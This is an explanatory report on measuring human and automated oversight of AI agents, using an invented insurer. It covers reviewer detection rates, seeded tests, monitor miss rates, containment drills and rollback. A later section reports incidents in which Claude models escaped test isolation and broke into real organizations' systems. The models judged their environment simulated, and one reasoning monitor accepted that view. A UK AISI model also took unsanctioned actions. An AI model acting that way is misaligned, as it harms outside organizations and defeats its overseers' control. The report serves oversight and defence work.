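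Because good actions outnumber bad ones 49 to one, more than half of the rejections are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is tiny. Each false alarm may mean a late payment for an insurance customer.

The other 11,400 actions go ahead without approval. If 0.1 percent of those are bad, they add 11.4 bad actions a day, for a total of 23.4. Review catches 8.4 of the 23.4, or 36 percent. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 12, or 51 percent. A report that "our reviewers catch 70 percent of errors" would be true of the actions they review, but the rate for the whole operation is roughly half that.

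The 36 percent depends heavily on the error rate among actions that nobody reviews. If that rate were 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, review would catch only 24 percent of all bad actions. So the insurer needs a good estimate of that rate, even though it is very small.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the insurer wants to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that its reviewers miss fewer than 5 percent of bad cases. If their true miss rate is exactly 5 percent, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted cases is 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1 percent for 58 cases and 4.8 percent for 59. The insurer therefore needs at least 59 planted cases if the reviewers catch them all, and at least 93 if they miss one.

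Even reviewers who miss only 1 percent of bad cases would fail this test almost half the time, because they have a 55 percent chance of catching all 59. An assessor who expects a few misses should plant more cases and decide in advance how many misses to allow. Adding cases after a miss until the result looks acceptable would be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the unreviewed actions. To support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1 percent, the insurer must check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no errors. If the rate were 0.1 percent, a sample that size would contain no errors just under 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000). At four minutes per action, the check takes 200 hours. The insurer's 1 percent sample covers 114 actions a day, so reaching 3,000 would take about 26 working days, and the count should start again if the AI company replaces the model during that time.

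This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 70 percent, the insurer needs about 4,300 clean results. It should therefore also plant some bad cases in the sample to test the reviewers.

Both calculations treat the cases as independent. If ten planted cases all stem from one misunderstanding of the policy, a reviewer who shares it will miss all ten, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. The assessor should report a separate score for each kind of failure and should not let a high score for duplicate payments offset a low one for wrongful refusals.

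### Working out what happened in a finished case

After catching a bad payment, the insurer must understand how it happened before it can correct the agent or find other affected customers. A reconstruction test measures whether reviewers can work this out. Reviewers receive the ordinary records of finished workflows, some of which contain faults, and have a limited time to examine them. For each workflow, they state what the agent did, what information it relied on, whether the result is right and, if not, which step first went wrong. The assessor already knows what happened and scores each answer separately.

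*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It studies Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company first used it for tasks such as comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task gave a wrong result. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

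In a second study, 12 people judged tasks that the agent had already finished, using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text summary with citations, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gaps are only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

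The researchers then combined the best features into one display and tested it against the original with 12 new participants. The participants judged 73 percent of answers correctly with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old. If the insurer bought a better dashboard and asked reviewers how well they understood the agents, it could easily conclude that the dashboard had worked even if the reviewers caught no more mistakes.

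### What experiments on overseers have found

People who oversee AI systems are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would correct a discriminatory system. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. According to the study's abstract, the overseers followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025) adds that fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

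These professionals didn't simply approve the advice. They departed from it 45 percent of the time, but equally often for both systems. In terms of the table above, that resembles a team whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Bias is particularly hard to catch by reviewing recommendations one at a time, because each may look defensible on its own. The result therefore doesn't show that the same people would miss a duplicate payment.

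In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults that people could find in a single case. Thirty-six participants each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

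Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They hadn't simply skipped the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory check. The losses came later:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
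| Fixed the defect after getting this far | 26 |

Participants found and fixed the other two defects by less targeted means. In the billing task, a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. A log that records only "reviewer ran a test" doesn't show which test the reviewer ran.

Confidence was not a reliable sign of success either. Participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they had missed the defect. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Skill in the underlying work also mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results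 give the insurer a reason to choose reviewers who know claims over those who know the software.

In Anthropic's test of approval requests, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent) and the company's automated monitor blocked 937 (89 percent), according to the website Hyrax. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed level. Anthropic was making the case for its own monitor, but the decline in people's blocking rate fits what users say about their own habits.

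Supervision can also help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who watched agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as a preselected option that the user may not want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which would produce many false alarms in a claims department. They were also less aware of the manipulative designs, because watching the agent took up their attention.

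The participants in these studies were mostly volunteers doing short tasks with nothing at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the whole field for relying mainly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A claims reviewer with ten years' experience might do much better than a student using an unfamiliar program, or might do worse after the 80th case of the day. The experiments are good evidence that detection rates can be far below what reviewers believe, but they are a poor guide to the rate at a particular insurer.

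### Why seeding can flatter reviewers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. People seem to give up sooner when targets are rare, since they look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

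Earlier vigilance research had found something similar with signals that appear briefly and vanish. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening the image stays until the expert moves on. An insurance file also stays in view, so the screening experiments are the closer comparison, although reading a claim is not much like searching a picture.

This is a problem for seeded tests. At the invented insurer, 2 percent of reviewed cases are normally bad. Planting six bad cases a day raises that to 3 percent, and planting 60 in one day would raise it to 11 percent. Reviewers who keep seeing bad cases will look harder, so the assessor will measure how well they do when errors are unusually common.

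In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A second experiment had two targets, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The more often a target appeared there, the more people improved at finding it, and they did not improve at finding a target that never appeared there. Further tests suggested that the improvement came from people's sense of how common a target was, rather than from the feedback they received.

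So if the insurer plants only duplicate payments, its reviewers may get better at finding duplicate payments and stay as poor as before at noticing wrongful refusals. The improvement also fades. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of extra targets wears off within a few dozen cases. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing: participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. (Only six people were in the second group.)

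Extra targets may also make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling targets from non-targets. In Chen and Howe's more realistic experiment, volunteers searched images for simulated tumors. Planted images raised the share that contained a tumor from 4 percent to 44 percent. Both detections and false alarms rose, and the volunteers' ability to tell images with tumors from images without them stayed about the same.

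Airports have tested screeners with planted cases for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and afterwards shows the screener a message that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. Many airports, following EU rules, retrain screeners who score below a minimum.

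The researchers then had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would put it. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags. A screener who spots a badly placed picture scores a hit without finding anything that a real attacker would hide. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. Those rates are not directly comparable with an airport's 88 percent score, which comes from a different test, but the airport should not assume that it would catch 88 percent of real weapons.

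Airports plant test images continuously, so any extra alertness the images produce is present on every shift. An assessor who plants cases for two weeks and then leaves has measured reviewers at a level of alertness that probably won't last. The insurer could therefore keep planting cases indefinitely, keeping them rare and changing the kinds often.

It can also check the seeded score against real mistakes. If reviewers really catch 70 percent of them, about 0.6 percent of the actions they approve are bad, so a careful second review of 500 approved actions should find about three. If the second review finds nine instead, the reviewers are letting through about ten bad actions a day while catching 8.4, and their real detection rate is nearer 44 percent.

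### Testing the monitors

Automated monitors need the same three measures. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent works in two stages, and the website gu-log (2026) lists the results the company published in March 2026. The first stage alone raised a false alarm on 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how many alarms people can handle.

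Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping, so the 17 percent miss rate has a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The full monitor missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial cases of another kind, in which data left the company. The second figure is more precise because it is based on more cases, but it is weaker evidence of what happens in real use.

The choice of test cases can matter more than how many there are. According to its abstract, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the same monitor, used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the monitor missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far and raised false alarms on 19.8 percent of the acceptable ones. The evaluators chose ambiguous cases on purpose, and another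 AI model did much of the scoring, with people checking it. Neither the 81 percent nor the 17 percent is the monitor's "true" miss rate, so a deployer has to test a monitor on its own agents' work.

A monitor's performance also depends on how much it is allowed to look up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review financial briefs that another AI had drafted, with errors planted in them. The reviewer caught none of the errors without access to the underlying accounts, 32 percent when it could look up one line, 48 percent with three lines and all of them with nine. It also checked more when its instructions said that errors were common. A monitor should therefore be tested with the same lookup limit and instructions that it has in normal use.

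Monitors may share errors with the agents they watch. If the insurer's monitor runs on the same model as its agents, both may misread the same policy clause, and the monitor will approve the mistake. A monitor that relies on the agent's account has a similar weakness. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record said so, even if the record was wrong. Chen and Howe cite evidence that people share errors too, in that when one person misses a target in a search, a second person tends to miss it as well.

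An assessor can measure how often the monitor and the reviewers miss the same mistakes by giving both the same planted cases. Suppose that out of 60 cases, the monitor misses 12 and the reviewers miss 18. If their errors were unrelated, about four cases would get past both (60 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.6), and together they would catch 94 percent. If nine get past both, they catch 85 percent, and the assessor should look at what those nine have in common. The planted cases should include mistakes the agents have really made, since the monitor is most likely to share those.

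### Agents that work faster than people can read

Some people doubt that human oversight is possible because agents act faster than anyone can review their actions. On this view, better reviewers would make little difference. Reid and colleagues list oversight "that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of systems with many agents.

The insurer would need 100 people to read everything, but approving only the riskiest actions, sampling the rest and following up a monitor's alerts is a different task.

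Sampling takes little reviewer time and finds patterns, but it rarely finds a particular error. With 114 checks a day and reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors, the insurer would find about one bad unreviewed action every 12 working days. That would eventually reveal that agents were using last year's policy terms, but it would not help most of the customers affected in the meantime.

A monitor can find more of the individual cases. Suppose the insurer uses one to check all 11,400 unreviewed actions, and it flags 80 percent of the bad ones and 1 percent of the good ones. Each day it would flag about nine bad actions and 114 good ones. If reviewers recognized 70 percent of the flagged bad actions, the insurer would catch about 15 of its 23 bad actions a day, or 63 percent instead of 36. This assumes the monitor can hold each flagged action until someone has reviewed it. The 123 alarms would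 also raise the reviewers' load from 75 cases an hour to just over 90, which is more than six people can handle. The insurer would have to hire a seventh reviewer or accept a less sensitive monitor.

A system's ability to identify cases that need human review can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

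Flags should not replace ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance program, where each jurisdiction has a target for payment errors. The simulated AI could detect only some types of error. When it flagged 60 percent of the errors of those types and people checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 did. With an AI that flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target without ordinary review and 27 with it. In this simulation, the weaker AI combined with ordinary review did better than the stronger AI alone, because ordinary review could find types of error that the AI could not detect.

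Nobody has yet established the best mix of automated and human-checked monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the balance between them as an open question. The insurer can answer it for its own claims by trying two or three arrangements and planting the same kinds of error in each. For payments that leave within seconds and can't be recovered, the objection still applies to every arrangement except approval beforehand or a monitor that can block the payment.

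## Whether the organization can stop an agent and handle an incident

When a reviewer or monitor catches a bad payment, the agent that made it is usually still running, and so are the others that use the same model. Time to containment is the time from an agent's first harmful action until it can do no more harm. To see where the time went, an assessor should split it into four stages: noticing that something is odd, recognizing that the agents are at fault, deciding to stop them, and stopping them.

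### Timing a stop

An unannounced drill can measure all four stages. At the invented insurer, the assessor starts a few extra agents that follow last year's policy terms and handle only dummy claims. These agents look like the others to the staff. The drill has the same safeguards as any seeded test, and the person on call can also cancel it if a real emergency happens.

The first stage begins with the first wrong payment, and each later stage begins when the previous one ends (the results are invented):

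| Stage | It ends when | Source of the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person reads an alert or reports something odd | Alert system, staff messages | 50 minutes |
| Recognizing | Someone states that the agents are at fault | Incident ticket, call record | 20 minutes |
| Deciding | Someone with the authority orders a stop | Message or call record | 12 minutes |
| Stopping | The last wrong payment arrives | The payment system's own log | 8 minutes |

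The total is 90 minutes. If the insurer started timing at the alert, it would report 40. An alert that nobody has opened doesn't end the first stage. A drill that nobody notices within four hours should be recorded as "more than four hours", not left out of the average.

The drills should happen at awkward times, such as lunch or a week when the head of claims is on leave. A few drills still can't prove much. Five in a row that end within 15 minutes are encouraging, but the insurer would have a 5 percent chance of that result (0.55^5) even if 45 percent of faults took longer.

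Stopping all 60 real agents delays real claims. If the assessor intercepts the stop order to avoid the delay, the drill doesn't test the last stage. The insurer could stop all 60 once a year, near the end of a working day, and stop only the test agents in the other drills.

### What each minute costs

Each of the insurer's 60 agents takes 25 actions an hour, so a fault they all share produces 25 suspect actions a minute. After 90 minutes, there are 2,250 actions to examine. At four minutes each, the review takes 150 hours, or just over three working days for six reviewers who do nothing else. If the agents are restarted and the reviewers have only their usual spare capacity of 15 cases an hour, the review takes almost 19 working days.

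About 560 of the 2,250 would be messages and small payments sent without approval, and the reviewers should start with those. They should also check the rest, because another agent may later rely on a wrong note in a claim file.

With a 15-minute containment time, the insurer would have 375 actions to examine, which is about half a day's work for the six reviewers. A faster stop button would not be enough to reach that time. Halving the noticing stage would save 25 minutes and leave 625 fewer actions to examine, compared with four minutes and 100 actions for halving the stopping stage.

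A rate limit, meaning a cap on how many actions an agent may take in an hour, reduces the number in a different way. Its effect depends on whether the fault makes the agents speed up (again with invented figures):

| Fault and limit | Actions in 90 minutes | Actions in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work at the normal 25 actions an hour | 2,250 | 375 |
| Same fault, limit of 15 an hour | 1,350 | 225 |
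| Agents repeat themselves, 200 actions an hour | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Same fault, limit of 30 an hour | 2,700 | 450 |

A limit of 30 doesn't reduce the agents' work on an ordinary day, and it prevents most of the damage from an agent stuck in a loop. But it does nothing about agents that make wrong decisions at their usual pace. A limit of 15 would help with those, but it would reduce the agents' normal work by 40 percent. The insurer could instead give each new version of the software to six agents first. A fault in the new version would then produce 225 suspect actions in 90 minutes, even without a limit.

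These calculations assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, but it may grow faster. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make the situation worse with further actions based on it.

### What stopping an agent involves

The insurer's stop procedure needs to do several things, roughly in this order:

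1. Hold whatever is already on its way out, such as payments in the queue.
2. Revoke the agents' credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give them access to other systems. Some tokens work until they expire, so closing an account may leave an agent with access for another hour.
3. End the processes that run the agents. Software that keeps services available may restart them automatically, so someone has to switch that off too.
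4. Stop any helper agents that the main agents have started, and cancel scheduled jobs.
5. Confirm that nothing still runs.

Few people could work out the second and fourth steps during an emergency. Robert Saul, who manages a team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, recommends working out these steps in advance. Saul (2026) advises listing each agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens (which let it act on behalf of someone else), along with the links through which one service trusts another. In an abstract for a workshop at NIST (2026), Saul writes that organizations deploy AI systems faster than they update their incident plans to cover them.

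For the last step, the assessor should rely on other systems' records, not the agents' own status display. The payment system, the email server and the claims database should show no activity from the 60 accounts, and the AI company's usage records should show no further requests to the model. The assessor should also wait for the next scheduled run, because a job that an agent has set up for six in the morning won't appear in these records at five the afternoon before.

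Ending a process can also destroy the record of what it was doing. If the insurer first cuts off the agents' access and pauses them, it can save their logs and working files before shutting them down.

A full stop isn't always the right response. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the organization can isolate without disrupting normal operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. The insurer might block payments but let agents keep reading claims, or stop only the agents that handle storm damage. An assessor should test these partial stops separately, because a block on storm claims may miss an agent that also handles burst pipes. Reversing the agents' completed actions and restoring data are separate tasks from containment.

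### Tabletop exercises and live drills

Many organizations practise for incidents by talking through one around a table. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute exercise in which participants take on roles and make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting (In-Q-Tel, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA has run larger exercises. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they examined how participants share information and what response procedures they use. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of CISA's playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

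A tabletop exercise is good at exposing confusion. The insurer may discover that two managers each expect the other to call the AI company, or that the only phone number they have for the company is a salesperson's. The exercise can also cover events too dangerous to stage, such as agents deleting every open claim. The security training organization SANS suggests a harder version with two or more serious incidents in the same week.

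A tabletop exercise begins with the facilitator telling everyone that something has gone wrong. That skips the noticing stage, which took 50 of the insurer's 90 minutes, and most of the recognizing stage. Participants also only say that they would revoke the credentials, so the exercise doesn't measure how long revoking them takes. At best, it gives a rough time for the decision.

Live tests can reveal differences that discussion would miss. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two simulated cyberattacks in which CISA got sharply different outcomes. Those exercises tested defenses against intruders, but an organization's plan for stopping its own agents could be just as hard to judge on paper. The insurer could first run a tabletop exercise to fix the obvious gaps cheaply, then measure its containment time with live drills.

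### The US practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on incidents that AI agents cause. The guidance calls these agents "SI agents". SI stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 29, 2026.

The ten practices are voluntary, but an assessor can use them as a list of things to test. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organizations that use SI to adopt them. The last column below applies the practices to the invented insurer and is not part of the guidance.

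| Stage | Practice | A test at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Have a test agent try to contact a system it doesn't need |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel readiness | Run an unannounced drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Time how long a strange action takes to reach a person |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Switch a monitor off and see whether anyone notices |
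| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Reconstruct one agent's last hour from saved records |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Time the stop at the payment system |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Ask what staff checked before the last restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | List every customer affected in a drill, and check the list |
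| Report | 9. Notify government | Ask staff which authorities they would tell, and when |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Compare a past public statement with the internal record |

Under the first practice, the agencies advise organizations to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. Under the second, they recommend drills, a severity scale and a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

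The guidance covers fewer incidents than the insurer has to worry about. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A payment above €1,000 without approval would probably count. If an agent tried to make the payment and the software blocked it, that could be a near-miss, which the guidance also covers. But if 60 agents misread a policy clause and underpaid customers, all within their permissions, that might not count. It also wouldn't count if an agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a customer's letter, because the guidance treats such actions as instructed. The insurer should use one stop procedure for all of these, since staff won't know the cause when they have to act.

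NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published its findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report, lists gaps in preparedness and response among the report's subjects. The agencies' remaining work includes clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should coordinate and divide responsibilities, and updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The October practices build partly on the current version of those guidelines, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025).

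For now, the insurer can't look up whether it or the AI company should investigate a fault in the model. It can ask the AI company during a drill and record how long the company takes to answer.

### Four incidents that went unnoticed for months

Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems on four occasions during Anthropic's pre-release cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told they had none, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates for three of the incidents, the earliest of which go back to April.

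Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on July 23, soon found signs of internet access, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24, it had identified the three incidents. On July 27, it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organizations. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything either.

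The fourth incident took place in January. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Of the four stages, noticing accounted for almost all of the delay. It took about three months for the April incidents and at least six for the January one, while recognizing, deciding and stopping took a day or two. If someone had tested Anthropic by ordering a stop and timing it, the company would probably have done very well.

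The harmful activity had also ended long before anyone noticed, because each run finished on its own after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Measuring containment only by when the agents stopped would make it look much faster than it was. The connection stayed open, so another run could have done the same thing, and the affected organizations didn't know they had anything to repair. An assessor should therefore record how long it took anyone to notice, even when an agent stops by itself.

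Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains part of the delay. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1 percent sample would have missed all six 94 percent of the time (0.99^6). With live monitoring of every run, the company would have had at least ten hours to raise an alarm.

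Whether monitoring would have caught the behavior depends on the monitor. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the past incidents, and those that can block actions live caught the behavior reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed one incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the good results are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new one.

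Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about the evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. If the insurer fixes the first cause it finds and restarts all 60 agents that afternoon, another fault may remain. A gradual restart with closer monitoring would be safer.

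Before resuming its own tests, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. In the fourth incident, the model had been unable to abort its task before it went on to break into outside systems. The insurer can test for this problem by giving an agent a claim that it can't settle and no obvious way to hand it back.

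All four incidents happened in tests where the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an insurer's agents will go wrong, but better evidence that a technically expert organization can fail to notice when its agents do. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

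### People outside the organization

Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance neglects the people an agent harms and leaves them dangerously exposed. The guidance does include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outside reports, but these steps are voluntary for the organization that runs the agent, and they help victims only after someone has noticed the incident. In Anthropic's case, the affected organizations did not hear of the incident for months.

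SANS suggests that an organization check whether its incident plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching its systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the organization would owe its customers.

The insurer's agents can also harm people who are not its customers, for instance by sending someone's medical report to a stranger. That stranger may know about the fault before any reviewer does. An assessor can have an outsider call the company's public phone number to report a strange message from an agent, then time how long the report takes to reach a person who can stop the agents.

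## Whether an agent's actions can be undone

When the invented insurer stops its agents after 90 minutes, it still has 2,250 suspect actions to deal with. It can undo some of them with a rollback, which returns its systems and records to their state before the agents acted. For others, it can only make up for the harm, and a few have no remedy.

### Restoring, reversing and compensating

| Repair | What it involves | At the insurer | What remains afterwards |
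|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved state | Replace the current records with an earlier copy | Return the claims database to its state at noon | No trace of the fault, but no trace of anyone else's later work either |
| Reverse a transaction | Carry out the opposite operation | Cancel a payment that is still in the queue | A log entry and a short delay |
| Compensate | Make up for an action that stands | Refund an overcharged customer, or correct a wrong letter | The customer was out of pocket or misinformed for a while |
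| No remedy | Nothing helps | A stranger has read a medical report, or a payment has left and the recipient has spent it | The whole loss |

An action can become harder to undo within minutes. Staff can cancel a payment while it is queued, but once it has arrived they can only ask for the money back.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, whoever does the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A complete log of the agents' actions may meet only the first requirement.

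The two researchers also sorted 536 agent tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more pessimistic. Reversibility can also depend on circumstances. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A deployer therefore has to test its own agents' actions in its own systems.

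### The repair bill

Suppose software can reverse 1,800 of the insurer's 2,250 actions, including those that only read a file and need no repair. Staff must reverse another 360 by hand at ten minutes each, which takes 60 hours. Nobody can reverse the remaining 90.

The six reviewers would probably also do the repairs, since people who know how to judge a claim often know how to repair one. Reading all 2,250 actions takes 150 hours, and the repairs bring the total to 210 hours, or more than four working days for six people who do nothing else. If the agents are running again and the reviewers have only their usual spare time, the work takes 26 working days. An assessor should check whether the plans for reviewing, stopping agents and repairing records all rely on the same six people, because the insurer may have counted their time once for each plan.

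The insurer could instead reverse the 1,800 actions without reading them and have the corrected agents redo the work. That would cut the reading to 30 hours and the total to 90, but it would also remove correct notes that staff may have since relied on.

The ten-minute figure should come from a trial in which staff reverse a sample of each kind of action in a copy of the system. If the true figure were 15 minutes, the repairs would take 90 hours instead of 60.

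### Testing a restore

Restoring the whole database looks quicker than repairing 360 actions by hand. Disaster-recovery planners set a *recovery point objective*, which is how much recent data the organization may lose, measured as a length of time. They also set a *recovery time objective*, which is how long restoration may take.

Railway hosts other businesses' software and databases, and its help page *Backups* lists daily, weekly and monthly backup schedules. The latest daily backup can be almost 24 hours old. If the insurer copied its database every midnight and had to restore it at the end of a working day, it would lose the records of all 12,000 actions its agents took that day and everything its staff entered. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so if nobody noticed a fault for five weeks, only a monthly backup would be old enough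 to help. For some databases, Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which archives changes as they happen and can restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

An assessor can find out whether the insurer meets its two limits with a restore test:

1. **Pick a past moment.** The assessor chooses it without warning, for example 2:10 last Tuesday afternoon. It shouldn't be the moment of a backup, since a real fault is unlikely to be so convenient.
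2. **Restore to a separate environment.** The copy must have no connection to the payment system or email, or it may send old payments again. (Railway's backups restore only into the project and environment they came from, so its customers would need another kind of copy for this step.)
3. **Check completeness.** Compare the number of claims and the total paid with outside records, such as bank statements. Open a random sample of claims with their attachments, and have a claims handler settle a dummy claim.
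4. **Identify the legitimate work that the restore would erase.** List what staff, customers and other agents did after 2:10, and ask how the insurer would put it back.
5. **Time it.** The clock starts when the assessor asks for the restore and stops when a claims handler can work, so it includes the search for the only employee who knows the password.

### When the records and the world disagree

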